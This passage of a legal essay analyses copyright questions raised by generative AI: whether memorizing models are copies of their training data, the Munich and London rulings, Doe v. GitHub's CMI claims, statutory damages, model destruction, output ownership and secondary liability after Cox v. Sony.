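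This test is flawed because ease of extraction depends on the method. Lemley and Cooper note that a passage with a probability of only 0.1% may still be extracted on the first attempt if the software searches for the most probable sequence instead of sampling at random. They also expect later methods to extract more. A model could then go from lawful to infringing without any change to its weights, which is odd for a rule about what an object contains. They call the likely result "unsatisfying as a policy matter."

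Haviv and colleagues argue that courts should judge outputs and stop treating memorization as proof of copying. They note that an encrypted PDF contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. They see extraction as different from opening a file because the person doing it supplies prior knowledge and effort. For example, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by first supplying other passages from the book. They also cite a case about a remote video recorder, in which the court held that the subscriber who chose the program made the recording, not the company running the machine.

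Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether training put it there. This is convincing for Harry Potter, because the researchers typed in a snippet and got back a book, and the other pages can't have come from the snippet. The objection is stronger against the fifty-token measurements, because someone would already need most of the book to recover it that way. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues warn that those measurements don't guarantee that anyone can reconstruct the book. The recorder case is about who made an output, and a recorder owner could still have a film on the disk before anyone pressed a button.

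Haviv and colleagues are more convincing when they say that memorization is generally a poor guide to infringement. Some memorized text, such as a phone number, has no copyright. An image generator can also produce a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that matches no training image, and that picture may infringe even though the model didn't memorize it.

### The Munich and London rulings

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on the status of a model within a week of each other and reached opposite results.

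The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. In the law firm Taylor Wessing's translation (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained in the model", considered it irrelevant that the model represents them as probabilities, and didn't think it had to settle how memorization works. The law blog TechnoLlama reports that the court found infringement in both the model and its outputs and granted an injunction, leaving the amount of damages for later. The court also rejected OpenAI's defense under the European exception for text and data mining. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found the exception so clearly inapplicable that it saw no need to refer the question to the EU's highest court, although it mentioned a pending Hungarian case that would clarify such questions.

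In London, Getty had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training and admitted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Its remaining claim was that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, the judge accepted that an intangible thing could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it does not store or reproduce any of Getty's works.

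The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed, and never claimed that the model stored copies. Getty's argument is close to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" theory that Samuelson, in July 2024, said American courts had been unwilling to adopt. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, Getty also seems to have been unable to show nearly identical outputs, whereas GEMA could show the lyrics. A court could therefore follow the Munich ruling if a model reliably produces a song, and still follow the London ruling if nobody has shown that a model produces a particular photograph.

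The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found the model had memorized the songs in the case and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information. After thirty pages on American fair use, the court also found that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

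OpenAI has appealed the lyrics ruling, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* expects the appeal to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* places the hearing in November 2026. The main question in Getty's appeal is whether an infringing copy has to contain an actual copy. The Hungarian case about Google's Gemini is still before the EU's highest court. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court thinks Google could be liable for infringing responses. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the judges.

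### Consequences for people who distribute weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add filters and change them when they fail. A developer who publishes the weights gives every downloader the whole model and can't supervise how they use it. Lemley and Cooper describe research in which training a model further on some books made it reproduce other books from its original training data. A developer's own tests may therefore miss memorized text that a later user extracts.

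If a model is a copy of a book, then making the model copies the book, and so does each download of the weights to a company's server, even if nobody prompts the model for the book. In the United States, the model's publisher could still argue that this copy is fair use, separately from any argument about training. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view would expose the publisher to claims over every memorized work, while Lemley and Cooper's test would expose it only to claims over works that are easy to extract. Under either approach the answer differs from book to book, so the publisher would have to test the model against particular works to learn the risk. Removing duplicates from the data before training is a better precaution than filtering outputs, because its effect stays in the weights.

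Under Haviv and colleagues' approach, publishing a model's weights would not in itself be infringement, and disputes would be about what people generate with them. The Munich rulings suggest that distributing a model in Germany would itself be infringement if the model can reproduce protected songs.

In the UK, distributors are safe under the Getty ruling as it stands. If Getty wins its appeal, Taylor Wessing (2026) presumes liability would apply only to the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, since the web version runs on servers abroad and nobody imports its weights. Stability AI could then keep offering British users the same model through a website, while a developer that gave the weights away would be infringing.

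## What developers and users stand to lose in court

Whether a model is a copy of its training data matters mainly for claims of copyright infringement. Doe v. GitHub, the first AI lawsuit that Samuelson explained to programmers, contains no such claim, even though the programmers who sued accused the companies of "software piracy on an unprecedented scale." In her July 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, Samuelson called this omission the biggest mystery in the case, because open-source licenses depend on copyright. She suggested that the programmers may still have been registering their code with the Copyright Office, which American owners must do before they can sue for infringement, or that they may have wanted to avoid arguing about fair use.

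### Missing notices and broken licenses

Many open-source licenses let anyone reuse a program as long as the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms stay with it. The programmers alleged that Copilot leaves out these details, known as copyright management information (CMI), when it reproduces their code. Their two main claims were that the companies had unlawfully removed CMI and violated the licenses.

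Section 1202 of US copyright law prohibits removing copyright management information (CMI), but a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant removed it intentionally or distributed copies knowing it had been removed. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

Samuelson illustrates this double requirement with Stevens v. CoreLogic. Stevens photographed houses for real estate agents, and his image files contained metadata that wasn't visible in the pictures. CoreLogic's software deleted the metadata when it shrank the files to make property sites load faster. Stevens sued and lost. By Samuelson's account, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) found that he had shown neither that CoreLogic removed the metadata intentionally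 nor that its loss would help anyone infringe.

GitHub and OpenAI relied on this case. Software that prepares code for training might similarly discard license notices as a side effect of cleaning up files. But the property sites displayed Stevens's photographs to sell houses, whereas Copilot gives code to people who want to reuse it. A programmer who never sees a license can't comply with it, so it is easier to argue that a missing notice leads to later infringement when the work is code.

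The second knowledge requirement also makes it hard for plaintiffs to avoid a fair use defense by bringing a CMI claim without an infringement claim. If the copying was lawful, a missing notice can't conceal an infringement. Samuelson had written that fair use "may not be a viable defense" to a CMI claim, but it can defeat one indirectly. In Kadrey, the authors also accused Meta of removing CMI from their books. Two days after his fair use ruling, Judge Chhabria (2025) rejected that claim too, reasoning that a company can't intend to assist an infringement when it correctly believes its use is fair.

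GitHub relied on its terms of service to answer the license claim. Every user gives GitHub permission to store and display their code, to "parse it into a search index or otherwise analyze it", and to share code from public repositories with other users. Training a model is arguably a way of analyzing code. The terms fit Copilot's output less well, because they let other users reproduce public code "solely on GitHub", and Copilot puts its suggestions into programs that may have nothing to do with the site. People also upload code that others wrote, and they can't grant rights that belong to someone else.

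### How the CMI claim failed

Samuelson reported in one column that the copyright management information (CMI) claim had survived in 2023, and in another that it had failed by 2024. The two reports are consistent because Judge Jon Tigar ruled on the claim more than once.

In May 2023 the judge let the programmers pursue their allegations that the companies had removed copyright management information (CMI) and distributed code without it. He dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud and two further CMI theories, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He later dismissed the surviving CMI allegations with leave to amend. Samuelson reported that dismissal in February 2024, in an earlier version of *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* on the website Lawfare. On June 24, 2024, he dismissed the allegations with prejudice, so the programmers could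 not revise and refile them. The magazine's July issue repeated Samuelson's February sentence, which was by then out of date.

The judge's reason was that the output was not identical to the programmers' code. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that an "identicality" rule requires a copy without CMI to otherwise match the original exactly. In September 2024, the judge allowed an appeal on this point before the rest of the case finished. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in February 2026, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits.

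The court ruled for the companies on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, first rejected the companies' argument that the programmers had suffered no injury. Their revised complaint contained examples of Copilot reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim", and the court found a substantial risk that it would happen again. But he held that they had not described a violation of § 1202 because, by their own account, Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice rather than removing one from an existing copy.

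This moves the argument from how closely the output matches the original to whether anyone removed anything. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting the companies, notes that a close match can be circumstantial evidence of removal but isn't enough on its own.

CCIA had warned that a broader rule could make people liable whenever they produced something similar to an existing work without copying its notice. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, makes a similar point for EFF, which also filed a brief. Both groups are right that § 1202 prohibits removal and doesn't create a general duty to give credit. But an awkward consequence of the ruling is that a developer whose model reproduces a function almost word for word, but never learned to attach the license, is better off under § 1202 than someone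 who copies the same function by hand and deletes the header.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether developers violate § 1202 by removing notices while preparing training data, because the programmers had forfeited that "input" theory by not preserving it for appeal. Samuelson's 2023 column had described the claim as the removal of notices from programs "ingested as training data". Other plaintiffs can still bring an input claim, but they will need good evidence of what happened to the files. In August 2026, a judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used in training, though Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist may revise the complaint.

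In Doe v. GitHub, the programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. Winning them could establish that AI companies have to respect open-source licenses, but it's unlikely to bring billions of dollars in damages. Contract damages normally compensate for an actual loss, and it's hard to put a dollar value on a missing credit in software that the author gave away.

### Statutory damages

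The programmers had originally asked for $9 billion. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, Samuelson quotes the complaint's calculation:

1.2 million users × 3 violations × $2,500 = $9 billion

The minimum award for one violation involving copyright management information (CMI) is $2,500. Microsoft had reported 1.2 million Copilot users in June 2022, and the plaintiffs assumed in their complaint that each had received one unlawful output. They counted three violations per output because the code lacked attribution, a copyright notice and license terms.

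The total depends almost entirely on these assumptions. If a court treated each output as one violation, the total would fall to $3 billion. If it also found that only one user in a hundred had received such an output, the total would fall to $30 million. The programmers' original count would produce $90 billion at the maximum of $25,000 per violation.

These are statutory damages, which plaintiffs can claim without proving how much they lost. Copyright infringement has its own range of statutory damages, and the award depends on the number of works infringed, not the number of outputs.

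| Claim | Range for each unit | Total for one million units |
|---|---|---|
| CMI removal, per violation | $2,500 to $25,000 | $2.5 billion to $25 billion |
| Ordinary infringement, per work | $750 to $30,000 | $750 million to $30 billion |
| Willful infringement, per work | $750 to $150,000 | $750 million to $150 billion |

A popular coding assistant could face a huge claim over copyright management information even if little code is involved, because every user adds violations. By contrast, an infringement claim grows with the size of the training set, even if hardly anyone uses the model.

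The statute gives little guidance on choosing an amount within either range. Awards for infringement need only be "just", and there are no criteria for CMI awards. Litigants have a constitutional right to have a jury decide the amount. Samuelson thinks very large awards would be hard to justify for works taken from the open internet, because the owners' actual losses may be tiny. She suggests that a modest multiple of the actual loss would be sensible even for willful infringement, though the law doesn't require juries to limit awards in this way.

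Copyright owners can claim statutory damages for infringement only for works they registered before the infringement began. An owner who registers later can still sue, but has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits from the work. Samuelson noted that The New York Times, Getty Images and the music publisher Concord regularly register their works and might qualify, whereas most plaintiffs in class actions would not. Claims involving copyright management information (CMI) do not require registration, which makes them attractive to open-source programmers.

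The Bartz settlement shows how much registration matters. After Judge Alsup's fair use ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over its library of more than seven million pirated copies. The class covered only about 482,000 works, since it excluded duplicates and books without a timely registration. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and any division between author and publisher. Judge Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025.

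Statutory damages for the same works would have cost Anthropic about $362 million at the minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. The settlement is roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, and it is a more useful guide to what a developer might pay than either figure. It is still far more than the authors lost in sales. If a book costs $30, Anthropic agreed to pay about a hundred times its price.

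Samuelson had warned that statutory damages could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. She said the largest companies could also afford substantial license fees, while many startups and nonprofits could not. Anthropic wasn't one of the three companies she named, but it could afford to settle, so she slightly underestimated which companies could survive. Her warning still holds for smaller developers. A university group that had used the same 482,000 books couldn't pay even the minimum statutory damages.

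### Orders to destroy a model

Four of the 16 complaints that Samuelson examined in 2024 asked courts to order the destruction of models. The New York Times made the broadest request. It asked the court to destroy every GPT or other language model, and every training set, that contains its articles, although it had sued only OpenAI and Microsoft. American courts have the power to order the destruction of infringing copies and of materials used to make them, but Samuelson described three obstacles to using that power against a model.

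Samuelson began by distinguishing a dataset from the model trained on it, since the training may infringe even if the model doesn't. This distinction makes it harder to justify destroying a model, but less so when someone can extract whole books from it, because a court may consider that model a copy. Even if a court decided that the weights weren't a copy, its power to destroy materials used in making infringing copies could still cover such a model.

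Stable Diffusion, like other open models, would be difficult to destroy because Stability AI released it publicly and could not track down every downloaded copy. A court could still order the company to delete its own copies and stop using the model. This would punish the company by taking away its product, but it would do little for the photographers because everyone else would still have the model.

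Finally, judges don't have to order destruction even when a plaintiff wins. Samuelson expected them to consider the non-infringing material in the training data, the investment in the model, and the effect on the public. This discretion is probably the most important obstacle to destruction, because it applies to every model. A judge who could award damages for a few thousand articles would need a strong reason to destroy a system that millions of people use for other things.

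Courts have given little guidance since then. Thomson Reuters had asked that Ross's model be destroyed, and Samuelson thought that case might show within a year how judges would react. The 2026 appeal instead dealt with whether Ross was liable. The Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it downloaded, but not the models it trained.

The plaintiffs in one class action against Alphabet sought remedies that went well beyond destroying a model. They asked the court to create an "AI Council" of "thought leaders" who would have to approve each use of the company's AI products before release. They also wanted to bar further commercial deployment until the products could follow a code of "human-like ethical principles", and to pay class members a share of gross revenues. Samuelson responded "good luck with that" and argued that legislatures should create regulatory systems.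 She was right to dismiss the request, because a judge in a copyright case can stop an infringement and compensate the owner but has neither the authority nor the staff to supervise everything a company does with AI.

### Who owns the output

Users may have no right to stop other people from copying what they generate. Samuelson discussed this problem in her July 2020 *Communications of the ACM* column, when lawyers had debated it for more than fifty years with little at stake commercially. *AI Authorship Revisited*, published five years later, explains the Copyright Office's position. People can own what they write or draw with the help of AI, as well as a creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI output, but nobody owns purely AI-generated material.

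Two applicants tested these rules. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image made by a program he had developed, and the Office refused because it had no human author. He challenged the refusal in court but had lost so far when Samuelson wrote. Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. After learning how Kashtanova had made the book, the Office limited the registration to the story and the arrangement of the pictures. Kashtanova later gave Midjourney a hand-drawn sketch of a woman's face with roses. The Office accepted that copyright covered the parts of the sketch still visible in the result, but not the colors and realistic features that Midjourney had added.

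The hardest question is whether writing a detailed prompt makes someone the author of the output. The Copyright Office said no, because users can't control how a system turns their ideas into a finished work, and because the same prompt can produce different results. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a developer can fix a model's random choices so that the same prompt always gives the same picture. But the user still wouldn't have decided where each line went, so the argument about control still holds.

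Some commentators told the Office that users become authors when they choose an output and adopt it as their own. They had some support from Alfred Bell v. Catalda, a mid-twentieth-century case in which the court suggested that an artist startled by thunder could claim the resulting accidental variation. Samuelson replies that the Supreme Court has since required human creativity, and that finding a beautiful rock doesn't give anyone copyright in its shape. The comparison works for a user who accepts the first picture a system produces, but less well for one who revises a prompt two hundred times, because that user is trying to change the picture rather than taking it as found.

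American copyright practice still requires a human author (Boderone and Stein, 2026, *Who Owns What Technology Creates?*). A software company's competitor may therefore be free to copy a module that Copilot wrote with little human editing. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because officials usually can't tell who or what made a work. Samuelson points out that Thaler could easily have registered the image by not mentioning the program.

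### When a user infringes

A user can also infringe copyright, for example by publishing a poem that a chatbot has memorized and reproduced. Infringement doesn't require intent, so the user may be liable even without knowing the poem's source. Copyright owners would usually rather sue the developer, which has more money. To sue the developer for the user's infringement, they need a theory of secondary liability, which makes one party responsible for another's infringement.

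The Supreme Court narrowed those theories in March 2026, in Cox v. Sony. Cox, a broadband provider with about six million subscribers, rarely cut off accounts that Sony Music had reported for sharing music illegally. A jury awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of roughly 10,000 infringements. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award.

Samuelson explains in the July 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM* that lower courts had long held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, and a provider is now liable for contributing only if it actively encouraged users to infringe or specially tailored its service for infringement. Cox had done neither, because it sold the same connection to everyone. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that a provider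 could now knowingly serve a company whose website held nothing but pirated works.

Samuelson counts AI developers among the beneficiaries. Many of the complaints against them allege that they contribute to outputs they know will probably infringe, and she considers these claims "almost certainly doomed". Her prediction follows closely from the new standard, at least when a plaintiff alleges only that a developer supplied a general-purpose product and knew its outputs would probably infringe. It doesn't cover claims that a developer encouraged infringement or itself infringed by copying works for training.

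The decision also leaves in place vicarious liability, which applies when a company has the right and ability to control an infringement and profits directly from it. Sony Music had lost its vicarious claim on appeal because Cox charged every subscriber its standard rates and so made nothing extra from piracy. Samuelson says such claims remain viable in general but does not predict how they would turn out against AI developers.

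### How the columns frame risk

Samuelson usually assesses legal risk in the same order, though she never sets it out as a formal method. She identifies the act the plaintiffs challenge and the claim that fits it, then considers whether the claim is likely to succeed. In the remedies column, she adds what losing would cost the defendant. This order is useful because the largest demand may depend on one of the weakest claims, as the $9 billion demand in Doe v. GitHub did.

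Suppose a company sells a program containing forty lines that Copilot reproduced from an open-source library, without the license. The library's author could sue the company for infringement. A CMI claim against GitHub over the output would probably fail after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and a claim that GitHub contributed to the company's infringement would have to meet the new standard from Cox. If the author had never registered the library, they could not recover statutory damages for infringement. The company might then realistically face a modest payment and the cost of rewriting forty lines.

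To prevent the problem, an engineer would need advice that the columns don't give, such as how to check generated code against existing licenses, what records to keep about training data, and whether to rely on a vendor's promise to pay a customer's legal costs. Samuelson also writes almost entirely about American law. A company that offers its model in Germany has to deal with the Munich court's rulings on memorized songs, even if American judges decide that its training was fair use.
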